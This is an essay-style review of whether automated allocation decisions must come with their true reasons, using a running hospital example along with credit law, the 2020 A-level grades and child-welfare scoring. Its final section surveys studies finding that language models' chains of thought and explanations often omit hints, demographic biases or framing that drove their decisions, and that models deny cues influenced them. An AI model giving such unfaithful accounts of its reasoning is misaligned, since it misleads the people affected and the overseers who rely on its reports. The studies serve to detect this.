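Although the managers lost either way, the rule made the agency itself, rather than its lawyers, think through the reasons it was relying on. The rule doesn't catch an agency that writes down a false reason at the start.

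In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision whose stated reason did not appear to be the real one. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court held that asking the question could be a reasonable choice on the evidence, but by five votes to four it sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed contrived. The government then dropped the question.

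This is almost the Chancellor's case, and the Court agreed with those who think a false reason wrongs the public even when a good one is available. It kept the exception narrow, since courts don't normally look into officials' minds without strong signs of bad faith, and an official may have unstated reasons as well as the stated one. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

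The rule for lenders is the strictest. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit the right to a statement of specific reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, says these reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. Hadfield's view that a bank may cite any legitimate reason that fits the facts would therefore be a poor guide to writing these statements.

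One method in the commentary compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose we apply it to Ana, and the average score of patients just above the hospital's threshold of 6 breaks down as follows.

| Factor | Ana's points | Average just above the threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.4 | 4.8 | −2.4 |
| Chronic conditions | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |

Ana's notice would have to name spending, but it would not have to state that her spending was too low or explain why spending matters. The commentary lets lenders name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant, though they must disclose the factor they actually used even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. So the rule gives people the reasons that drove the decision but almost no justification for them. Those reasons are still useful, since Ana would know what to complain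 about even if her notice listed only "last year's medical spending".

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, said that complex algorithms don't excuse lenders from it, and that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed narrowing other parts of Regulation B, on unintentional discrimination, discouraging applicants, and special lending programmes. The duty to give specific reasons is in the Act, so only Congress can remove it, but the Bureau can revise the commentary that contains the words "actually considered".

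### Reasons for the doctor who has to decide

Like the person refused, the doctor or recruiter who acts on a system's recommendation may need reasons. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues make this case in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022). They begin with "responsibility gaps", in which an AI system contributes to a harm and nobody can properly be held responsible. Closing such a gap often requires a person who is directly responsible for the decision. People are responsible only for what they understand well enough, so this person needs an explanation of the system's recommendation. The most suitable kind, they argue, gives reasons.

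They support this with a case in which the person and the system disagree. Suppose Ana's doctor thinks Ana should get the last place, and the system recommends Ben. Without a reason, the doctor can't tell whether the system picked up something she missed in Ben's record or recommended him because his care costs more. If it tells her that spending decided the recommendation, she can overrule it, or follow it knowingly and answer for her choice. Schmidt, in *That wasn't me!*, says much the same of recruiters who follow a recommendation not to invite an applicant.

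Muralidharan and Savulescu could reply that a sound argument for choosing Ben would serve the doctor just as well, since she could judge it and take responsibility for acting on it. That is true if she treats the argument as she would a colleague's opinion, but she is also deciding how far to defer to the system, and for that she needs to know what its choice was based on. If the system had only added up Ben's bills, an argument about his unstable heart might persuade her that it is good at spotting heart trouble when it had not assessed his heart at all.

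Taylor would object that a system has no reasons to give. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and two colleagues argue that explaining an AI's output by the system's own practical reasons can be fitting, partly because people use these systems for how well they work. It is enough for the doctor to know that spending produced the ranking, whether or not a machine can have reasons or be sincere about them.

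Not knowing how a system reached its answer can also prevent someone from knowing that the answer is right. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue for this in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, using the example of a doctor who relies on an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. Even a very accurate system can malfunction, and the doctor couldn't tell if this one had. So even when its prediction is true, she is right by luck, which isn't enough for knowledge. They treat the high stakes as important to the argument.

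The main question is whether a good track record is enough for knowledge. Many people would say they know the time from a reliable watch, even though they wouldn't notice if it had stopped a minute ago. Babic and colleagues take a similar view of paracetamol. But people soon find out that a watch has stopped, and drug trials measure the effect doctors want. Ana's doctor has neither kind of check on the ranking.

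The argument applies only as far as she relies on the system. If a second model points out that Ben has been to the emergency department four times this year, and she confirms this in his record, her knowledge of those visits comes from the record, however the model came to mention them. She still wouldn't know that Ben should come before Ana, because that also depends on the needs of Ana and every other patient the model's argument left out.

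### Detecting forbidden grounds

The most practical argument for requiring the stated reasons to be the real ones is that false reasons can conceal grounds that nobody should act on. Neblo (2014), in *Motive Matters*, gives the example of someone who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people, but defends his position with an argument that a reasonable person could accept. Almost every contested policy has a respectable argument on each side, so people with bad motives can almost always find an acceptable reason to give, and requiring one hardly constrains them.

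Neblo compares people who quietly let prejudice shape their politics to tax cheats, because everyone benefits when others keep their prejudices out of politics, but each person gains by exempting himself. He proposes a strong sincerity constraint, under which people should work out what they would decide on public reasons alone and support that, even if they could honestly defend something else.

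This test is hard to run on a person, but an engineer can come close to running it on an allocator. Suppose the hospital's score also includes a hidden 2-point penalty for patients from a poor district. Ana and Dana both live there, and Dana would score 7 without the penalty. The engineer removes the penalty and ranks everyone again. Some other patients' scores rise too, so the threshold goes up from 6 to 6.5.

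| Patient | Score with penalty | Result | Score without penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.9 | refused | 4.9 | refused |
| Dana | 5.0 | refused | 7.0 | admitted |

Dana missed out because of her district, so a letter that cited only her medical record would be false. Ana would have missed out wherever she lived. A letter telling her that her spending was too low would give a sufficient reason and pass Audi's test, but it would not tell her that the hospital had also marked her down for her address. Requiring true reasons in each letter is therefore not enough to expose a forbidden ground. Somebody has to see the whole rule or compare many cases. Deleting the district from the inputs may not stop a trained model from using it, since the model can often reconstruct a patient's district from other data.

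A justification alone can't reveal that a decision rested on forbidden grounds. There was a respectable case for refusing Dana, and it would have looked the same without the penalty. But auditors could find the penalty by examining outcomes, without reading anyone's letter, as Obermeyer and colleagues found a racial bias. The danger of forbidden grounds is therefore a strong argument for giving inspectors access to the reasons that drove the decision, but a weaker one for putting those reasons in Ana's letter.

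### Predicting the next decision

Babic and Cohen's two pilots showed that a false reason can mislead someone about what will happen next. The same could happen to Ana if the hospital defended its choice by saying it gives places to the sickest patients. Suppose she develops two more chronic conditions over the next year, while her spending stays at $3,000 and the threshold stays at 6. She would expect a place, but her score would be 2.4 + 3.5 = 5.9, and she would miss out again.

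The obvious way for a hospital to give a patient the true reasons for its decision is to tell her the real formula. The hospital could also make its stated justification true from now on, by promising to put the sickest patients first and correcting the system whenever it does otherwise. Courts do something similar when later judges follow the reasons in a published opinion, and lawyers can plan around those reasons without knowing what moved the judge who wrote them.

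So a justification alone could satisfy this argument if the hospital is bound by it. Muralidharan and Savulescu need a similar commitment from their banker, who is supposed to approve anyone who meets the stated rule, whatever the model recommends. The commitment means little if staff rarely overrule the system, and nothing if the hospital retrains the model every year and generates new justifications to match.

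### Respect for the person refused

Ana might feel wronged to learn that the hospital invented its reason, even if the decision involved no forbidden ground and she never applied again. *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* has an example that helps to explain why. Ada and Ben (not Ana's rival) own a grocery shop together and take turns buying the stock. Ada comes back with several large boxes of ice cream and explains that she loves chocolate ice cream. Even if Ben is happy with the purchase, perhaps because he likes another of the brand's flavours, Ada has treated him disrespectfully by spending their shared money as if it were hers alone.

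If Ada had said that customers love ice cream, she would have given Ben a reason he could assess. The paper uses this example to argue that officials should give reasons that people can assess. But suppose Ada considered only her own taste and says that customers love ice cream only because it sounds better. The reason is now a good one, but most people would think she had treated Ben worse. He was entitled to have her consider the shop's interests when she chose, and she didn't do that, even if she gave a good argument afterwards.

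Ana's complaint is similar if someone at the hospital knew that the ranking followed spending and told her it followed need. Her complaint is less clear if nobody knew what the trained model based its ranking on, because then nobody lied to her about the reasons for the ranking, unless the letter claimed to report them. She could still say that the hospital never considered whether spending was a fair way to choose between her and Ben, and that it left the choice to a system without finding out how the system would make it.

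A justification can meet part of this demand. It gives Ana an argument that she can examine and reject, which is more respectful than a bare score, and it doesn't deceive her if it is honestly labeled. But a justification can't make it true that anyone took her illness into account before refusing her. The hospital could take it into account only by changing how it decides.

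## The view that the system must be justified, not the single decision

If Ana's hospital changes how it decides, the result may change for every patient on the list. Pamuk therefore wants officials to give a justification that covers the data, the model, the staff who use the scores, and the people who gain or lose. Citizens must be able to understand the justification, and it must appeal to values instead of describing calculations.

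### What officials have to justify

Pamuk distinguishes five things that officials could justify:

1. why one person got the decision she did
2. the rule that the algorithm applies
3. the choice of what the system should optimise
4. how, and how well, developers trained it to do that
5. its effects on different groups in society

Counterfactuals mostly concern the single decision, and technical disclosure mostly concerns the rule. Pamuk would focus on the other three, where people made choices they can defend. Perhaps nobody can explain why a parent's shopping habits predict harm to a child, but officials can explain why they wanted to predict harm, which mistakes they considered worse, and which families the system has affected most.

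Publishing the model's technical details would not be enough. Pamuk argues that it gives the public more information than they can absorb, without enough help to interpret it. People then depend on experts, who often work for the companies that built the system and can choose what to emphasise.

Pamuk also thinks citizens should set the standard. A new algorithm creates winners and losers much as a new budget or benefit rule does, so Pamuk wants citizens to judge it as they would a policy, through public hearings, the press, protest and pressure on elected politicians. On this view, officials are allowed to give partisan reasons that some citizens reject. Binns, by contrast, wants reasons that all reasonable people could accept, but Pamuk thinks this requirement leaves citizens as passive recipients of justifications.

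### The 2020 A-level grades

In 2020, because of Covid-19, the British government cancelled A-levels, the school exams that largely decide who gets into which university. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, described the replacement in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Using the estimates unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Ofqual wanted grades to keep their value and didn't want students to gain because their teachers were unusually optimistic.

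Its model therefore predicted each school's spread of grades from its past results, adjusted for the current students' earlier exam scores. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Suppose the prediction for a class of 20 is two As, six Bs and twelve Cs. The student ranked third gets a B, even if her teacher is certain that she deserves an A. For very small groups, the model relied more on teachers' estimates because no statistical method could predict their grades reliably.

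Ofqual's model lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had estimated. According to Pamuk, good students at large state schools lost the most. After protests, the authorities went back to the teachers' estimates, and the head of Ofqual and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts. A counterfactual explanation would have shown a student that she needed to rank higher in her school, which would have put more work on the people the system treated worst. Pamuk thinks the government's account of why it wanted to hold down grades and which schools had lost out as a result was more useful to the public.

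Pamuk adds, too quickly, that the algorithm passed the tests Lazar would set, since ministers had authorised it, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate on legally protected grounds. Lazar also wants people to know the rules, and *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the models in all four UK nations, reports that the regulators did not publish their full methods before results day.

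The evidence about who lost is also more mixed than the protests suggested. Carr (2020), in *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades*, reported from Ofqual's figures that poorer pupils' grades had fallen further. Ofqual replied in *Annex Q* (2020) that the adjustments were similar overall, with richer students losing more at the top grades and poorer students at the lower ones. The Office for Statistics Regulation noted that the regulators' analyses showed no widening of the gaps between groups, and it saw the belief that poorer students had lost out as a key cause of the anger.

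So the public may have punished officials partly for a widening of the gaps that didn't happen. But judging the system by whether the gaps widened is itself a choice of standard. A student could accept the figures and still object that her school's past results had capped her grade. Citizens have to decide whether that is fair, as Pamuk says, although they will decide better with the figures.

### An open system that nobody defended in public

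Allegheny County's child-welfare tool uses records from services such as welfare, courts and jails to score each child referred to the county's screening centre. Staff consider the score when deciding whether to send an investigator. The county released much of its data, described its methods, and commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study.

Researchers used this openness to reach conflicting conclusions. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Another team found racial disparities in the predictions, but also found that staff had reduced these disparities by distrusting the predictions. Others have argued that the tool discriminates against the poor. Pamuk objects that county officials never explained their goals and trade-offs in a public forum that would reach the families most affected. A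 hearing could have made officials say how large a disparity they would tolerate, and for what benefit, though it wouldn't have settled the researchers' factual disputes.

### Publishing the design

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, specify more exactly what an operator should publish. Ana's hospital would have to disclose:

| Element | What the hospital would publish |
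|---|---|
| Value | The goal and any limits on pursuing it, such as helping the sickest without favouring one race |
| Translation | How it turned the goal into something measurable, such as next year's spending |
| Performance | How it tested the system, on what data, and with what results |
| Consistency | Proof that it applies the same algorithm to everyone |

Loi and colleagues give the example of a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor might have to disclose that it trained the system to treat admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Security experts could object to that without knowing how the software recognises faces. Similarly, anyone who read that a hospital measures need by spending could have raised the main objection to the programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Loi and colleagues want operators to publish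 their reasons so that people can criticise them, but don't expect the reasons to persuade everyone.

### When a good system gets one patient wrong

Suppose the hospital now ranks patients by predicted illness, and its predictions are usually right but underestimate Ana's. Loi and colleagues argue that refusing her can still be just. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm pursues justifiable goals and achieves them to a justifiable degree.
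2. Some mistakes are unavoidable, because the missing information doesn't exist, costs too much or would invade people's privacy.
3. The hospital applies the algorithm consistently.
4. So its decisions are just, including the mistaken ones.

This view draws on Rawls's account of economic justice. Rawls judged the institutions that produced people's shares of wealth, rather than each share separately. He asked whether those institutions were just, considering their general effects, and whether officials ran them impartially.

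Ana might accept all this and still ask for an exception. Loi and colleagues reply with the example of a hospital that allocates a life-saving treatment by lottery. One day the person in charge recognises the head physician's son and simply gives him the treatment. An arbitrary exception like this fails to treat the other patients with equal respect. If everyone who wanted an exception got one, the system would no longer achieve the goals that justify it.

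But the hospital could also let any patient submit new medical evidence, and rank her again if the evidence shows that she is sicker than the model predicted. That rule would also be consistent, and it would make the system better. Ana would especially need it if the mistake came from the clerk who left two conditions off her record, since applying an algorithm consistently to a false record doesn't make the result fair.

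Rawls also supports this view less than he first appears to. He distinguished procedures that define a fair result, such as a fair bet, from procedures that aim at a result we can describe independently. A criminal trial is the second kind, and Rawls called the conviction of an innocent person a miscarriage of justice even when everyone had followed the law. A list meant to help the sickest resembles a trial more than a bet. The argument gives the hospital a good defence against the charge of treating Ana arbitrarily, but she can still say that the result was unjust and ask for a way to correct it.

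### Who has to answer

Publishing a design achieves little unless someone has to defend it. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, describes accountability as a social practice in which people with power explain themselves to a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or the press. The forum can question them, judge their answers and impose consequences. An algorithm's designers and users can take part in this practice, but the algorithm can't, because it has no beliefs or obligations and can't face consequences.

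Johnson compares this with the collapse of a bridge. If a beam failed, investigators ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the engineers specified the wrong size, the builders installed it wrongly, or someone allowed too much weight on the bridge. In each case there is an accepted standard, and there are people who should have met it. Ana's refusal could likewise be the fault of the vendor who chose the target, the clerk who kept the records, or the managers who set the cut-off. But Johnson finds few agreed standards for choosing training data or deciding when a model is accurate enough, so it is harder to show that any of them did something wrong.

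People can help create such standards by demanding answers before anyone agrees they are entitled to them. The A-level case had a forum and consequences, whereas Allegheny, on Pamuk's account, had plenty of information but no such process.

### When shared values are part of the problem

Benton (2022), in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, objects to Binns that public standards may themselves be unfair. Even values that everyone shares can exclude people, and those who hold them may not notice. Suppose someone posts online that Allah is the only God and all other gods are false. Moderation software built around liberal tolerance might remove the post, and later generations might regard that as discrimination against believers. Benton therefore wants each generation to audit the moral assumptions behind its algorithms, but leaves open how to do it.

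Binns has a partial reply. He expects common principles to come from reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. This already involves questioning accepted values. People can also use public reason to reject many inherited prejudices. If landlords have long rejected tenants because of their religion, a scoring system trained on those decisions is as hard to justify as the landlords' decisions were. But this works only for prejudices that already conflict with the shared principles, and Benton is worried about the others.

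An auditor also needs a standard for calling a system biased. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025) argues that publicly accusing an algorithm of bias often amounts to demanding that others change it, so the accusation should rest on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. In one of its examples, trained staff detect 90% of serious cases of a diabetic eye disease, while an algorithm detects 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. Egalitarians may call this biased, but people who only want everyone to get good enough care may not. If the algorithm detected only 89% in the first group, below the existing standard of care, both could object.

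This is a useful warning to auditors who treat every disparity as an injustice. But it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which moral views are reasonable, and Benton would want to audit that decision too. Pamuk responds by keeping the standards open to political challenge, which lets people revise them, though a majority that shares a prejudice may not want to.

### When the learned objective differs from the published one

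People wrote the A-level formula, so anyone who understood it could see what it favoured. A trained model is harder to defend. Suppose the hospital trains a neural network to predict how many active chronic conditions each patient will have next year. It accurately reports this target, its goal of helping the sickest, and the network's good results on past patients. But the network has learned to favour people who often see specialists, because in the past data they were nearly always the sickest. If the hospital then starts serving a rural district where sick people rarely see specialists, the network will tend to rank them too low.

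| Patient | Chronic conditions | Specialist visits | Place under the stated goal | Place under the learned objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | yes | no |
| Ben | 2 | 9 | no | yes |

The hospital has justified helping the sickest, but its network ranks patients by specialist visits. Proof of consistency shows only that the network applies the same rule to everyone, whatever that rule is. The argument from Rawls fails at its first step, since nobody has justified ranking patients this way. Pamuk's proposal has a similar gap, because the learned objective is part of the rule that the algorithm applies, and Pamuk would direct officials' efforts elsewhere. Reports on the system's effects might eventually reveal the problem if someone compared districts, but only after the hospital had refused people like Ana.

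Loi and colleagues partly anticipate this. They want operators to disclose where their test data came from, because a system tested in one country's hospitals may do worse in another's. To address the problem fully, the hospital would also need to test cases where its goal and other plausible objectives give different answers, as they do for Ana and Ben. Average accuracy on past patients reveals little if such cases were rare. Testers could also change only the number of specialist visits in a record that already shows how ill the patient is. If the score changes a lot, the network is probably rewarding the visits themselves.

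Doctors should examine a random sample of patients in every district, including people the system refused, so that the hospital has a measure of illness that doesn't depend on its own records. The hospital would have to repeat the tests after retraining and prove that the version it tested is the one it uses. Outsiders should choose some of the cases, because developers who know them in advance can train the network to pass. Such tests can rule out the rival objectives that somebody thought of, but this leaves open whether any amount of testing could identify the learned objective. If the network fails, the hospital must change it or defend what it actually favours.

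### Where the four views part

Some of the disagreement between the four views is factual. It depends on whether anyone can find out what a trained system favours, whether the reasons a language model writes match what caused its decision, whether doctors and officials know their own reasons any better, and how well people can tell a sound justification from a merely persuasive one. Other questions are conceptual, and experiments alone won't answer them. Can a good reason justify refusing Ana if it played no part in the refusal? Does a fair system wrong the people it misjudges? Does the hospital owe its account to Ana, to her doctor or to the public? Can a machine be sincere about its reasons, or can only the people who run it?

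## Whether language models' stated reasons match what moves their decisions

Suppose Ana's hospital replaces its scoring formula with a large language model that reads each patient's record, writes out a chain of thought, and then answers yes or no. Unlike a share of 0.4 for spending, this text reads like a person thinking through a case. If it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer, the hospital can put its reasons in Ana's letter and satisfy people who want to know the real basis for the decision. If it isn't faithful, the text may argue fluently for the answer without giving the reasons that produced it.

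### Changing one thing and reading the text

Nobody can tell whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by reading a single text, because a false account can be as coherent as a true one. Researchers therefore give the model the same question twice with one thing changed. If the answer changes but the reasoning text doesn't mention what was changed, the text has omitted something that affected the answer.

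Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added cues that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers followed the cues, but their reasoning gave other reasons without mentioning the cues.

Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence of honesty. When further training made models rely on hints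 more, they still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, most of them newer, using 498 questions. The share of texts that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's training and family predicted this share better than its size did.

Another of Young's results matters more to someone in Ana's position. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. Young thinks the models suppress the information, though a short answer also leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, if the hospital based Ana's letter on the final answer, the letter could omit a reason that appeared in the reasoning text.

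### Loans, jobs and university places

A hint planted in a quiz differs from a patient's race or address. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested allocation directly by giving seven models 1,336 CVs paired with job descriptions, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications, and asking for a yes or no on each.

They were looking for what they call unverbalized biases, which are factors that shift decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. To test a factor, a program rewrites every application in two ways, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes or weakens it. Let D⁺ be the applications that the model accepts only with the factor, and D⁻ the ones it accepts only without it. The factor is an unverbalized bias if

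1. D⁺ and D⁻ differ in size by more than chance would explain, and
2. the reasoning texts cite the factor in no more than 30% of the cases in D⁺ and D⁻.

The test for chance is necessary because almost any rewording flips a few of a language model's answers. McNemar's test ignores every application on which the decision stayed the same and calculates

(|D⁺| − |D⁻|)² / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

Suppose the hospital runs 1,000 records through its model twice, once with an address in a rich district and once with an address in a poor one. Sixty patients get a place only with the rich address, and 20 only with the poor one. The test statistic is 40²/80 = 20, and chance alone would produce a value at least this large less than once in 100,000 tries. With a 45–35 split, 80 decisions would still change, but the statistic would be 10²/80 = 1.25, a value chance would match or exceed about a quarter of the time.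 Only the 60–20 split is good evidence that a rich address helps. The test would miss a factor that helped as many people as it hurt. Because the researchers tried many factors, they required stronger evidence for each one than the usual 5% standard.

In their clearest example, they added a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation to loan applications and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion, a net difference of about 90 in 2,500. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with identical finances, it treated debt as an insurmountable problem when refusing one applicant, but wrote that creditworthiness outweighed the debt when approving the other. The refused applicant would receive a sensible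 explanation about debt with accurate figures.

In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people without citing race. The effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. The method also found factors nobody had thought to look for. Two models approved more loans when the application used formal language, and one preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish although the job description didn't mention languages.

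None of this shows by itself that a model treated anyone unfairly. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, for any systematic shift in decisions that a factor causes, and some of these factors may be legitimate. A lender would struggle to defend a preference for formal prose. A hospital might have a good reason to consider a patient's age, but someone would still have to give that reason.

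Many factors that changed decisions in the study were also cited as reasons in the models' reasoning texts, including international experience and how close the applicant lived, so the study doesn't show that these texts are worthless. In the loan test, the other six models' texts cited religion too often for it to qualify as unverbalized. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models. Its texts mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of ordinary cases, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

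A text can mention a factor and still misdescribe its role. Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as verbalized even when the text dismisses it, as Grok's did when it called demographic details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If those details changed the decision, that statement is false, but the method would still count it as disclosure. The method would also miss a factor that the texts left out of two-thirds of the flipped decisions, because a factor mentioned in more than 30% of them counts as verbalized. The researchers report that moving this threshold makes little difference, because texts tended to cite a factor either often or hardly at all.

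The method was tested on a model instructed to favour certain applicants, either openly or in secret. It flagged 85% of the secret preferences and, correctly, none of the open ones. Its main weakness is that it relies on language models to propose the factors and rewrite the applications. It misses any factor the model doesn't propose, and a rewrite can change more than it should. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors because the rewrites changed too much, but some flawed ones probably got through.

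The CVs came from Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. With a simple prompt, four models showed little bias, but when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company Meta, the models began to favour Black and female applicants. A vendor who tested only the simple prompt would have declared the system fair. Arcuschin and colleagues put these effects at 6 to 12 points and think the effects they found are smaller because their models reasoned before answering. Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias to low levels by altering the models' internal representations, which is good evidence that race and gender were driving the decisions.

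Instructing models to ignore gender worked less well. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when assessing Japanese CVs, even when the prompt told them to disregard names and gender. A hospital could therefore truthfully tell Ana that it had instructed its model to ignore her sex, although her sex may still have affected the decision.

### Stated reasons that make no difference

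An explanation can also cite something that didn't affect the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested for this in a decision similar to Ana's, whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. The researchers edited the records of patients whom language models had rejected so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the models again. The best of the ordinary language-model methods changed its decision in only 65.0% of cases, and another did so in 48.9%.

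Some of these patients may have had further problems that the text left out, in which case the stated reason was real but not the only one. A patient could then spend months dealing with it and be refused again. The paper's own system avoids this by deriving the decision and the reasons together from formal versions of the trial's rules. This suits a trial with written criteria, but it wouldn't help Ana's hospital choose among patients who all meet them.

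*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests newer models than the hiring and loan studies did, and reports both omitted and irrelevant reasons. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether to launch an AI system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. They first chose whether to look at safety evidence or launch without it. If they looked, they could then halt the launch, go ahead, or fix part of the problem. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and halting scored zero.

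Tafveez changed one detail in cases where a model had launched without looking, then checked the model's new decision and explanation. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Change | Decisions that flipped | Explanations that mentioned the change |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the evidence becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| The possible harm becomes more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A named safety report replaces scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |

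The explanations were accurate about cost and mostly accurate about harm. They often omitted the change in how the evidence was presented, even though this change reversed at least half the decisions in most models without adding any information about the risk.

Probability showed the opposite mismatch. When Tafveez raised the chance of a problem to 70%, over 90% of Sonnet 4.6's explanations mentioned it, but only 30% of its decisions changed. That share was even lower for GPT-5.5 and o3, and only Opus 4.8 changed most of its decisions. Yet nearly all the explanations presented the choice as a weighing of expected gains and losses, which should depend heavily on probability. If every problem led to a failed launch, launching blind would be worth 75 points at a 10% chance of a problem (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150) and −75 points at 70% (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 150).

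Tafveez chose cases where a change was likely to matter, so the percentages show which changes can affect a decision but not how often they do. A new number is also easier to mention in an explanation than a change in presentation. The explanations did well on decisions about whether to halt. When Tafveez made a known fault harder to fix, all four models switched to halting every time, and every explanation mentioned the change.

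### Choosing between patients

An apparent mismatch between a model's reasons and its decisions can be a moral disagreement between the model and people. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models which of two patients should get a kidney. One had no unhealthy habits, and the other had damaged his health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. The models agreed with people that the second patient was responsible for his behaviour. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the first patient, while models with reasoning switched on did so 9.4% of the time and usually chose at random.

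The reasoning texts suggest that the models' views about responsibility were not empty talk, although the ratings and choices alone might give that impression. Most texts in which a model held the patient responsible but still chose at random described it as unfair to let responsibility decide. On a seven-point scale, the models rated the unfairness of allocating by past behaviour at 5.6, compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent but apply a different moral principle from most people.

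That seems right as a description of the texts. It is less certain that fairness drove the choice, because nobody removed that consideration to see whether the choice would change. If it did, patients can at least dispute that reason. Babic and colleagues, who think tossing coins for organs would normally be wrong, could object to this rule directly. They couldn't if the text had cited tissue match while the model chose at random.

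*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that models' moral justifications usually matched their choices. Across all the models it tested, the two were fairly closely related, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mismatches were worst in some mid-sized models and mildest in the largest reasoning models. The researchers didn't change any factor to test its effect on the choices, so the study can show that a justification doesn't fit a choice, but not what caused the choice.

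In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. They added a short cue in favour of one group, then the same cue in favour of the other, and asked the models about the cue afterwards. The cues shifted choices by 15 percentage points on average, but 17.7% of the statistically significant shifts went against the cue. For example, a plea for the old could make a model save the young more often.

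After each choice in a sample of trials, the researchers asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence its decision, and whether it had succeeded. In 78% of the trials where a cue had backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. This varied a lot between models. Cues rarely backfired with DeepSeek on this task, but when they did, 92% of its answers acknowledged that the cue had affected the choice.

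The 78% figure somewhat overstates how often these denials were false. Suppose a plea for the old raises the share of trials in which a model saves the young from 50% to 65%. If the plea only pushed choices in that direction, 50 of every 65 choices to save the young would have happened without it, and a denial would be correct in those cases. Nobody can identify those cases from the answers. Still, the result is a warning to any hospital that plans to ask its model why it refused Ana, at least until developers can train models to report their criteria reliably.

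### When the answer depends on the text

Chain of thought is more likely to be faithful on hard problems. A model that can't reach the answer directly has to use the text as working space, much as people use paper for long division. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much the answer depends on what the model has written. They took correct solutions, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. If the final answer was then wrong, the text had probably influenced it. They ran this test on Gemma 2 9B, a small model.

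| Task | Correct before the mistake was added | Wrong after a mistake was added to a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the school maths problems, the model usually got the right answer despite the mistake in its written steps, so those steps mostly did not determine its answer. On harder tasks, its answer followed the mistake far more often. The researchers used different kinds of mistake for maths and for the other tasks, but the pattern held when they compared the same kind across tasks. The pattern was weaker in a small model trained for reasoning, whose answers followed the mistakes less often.

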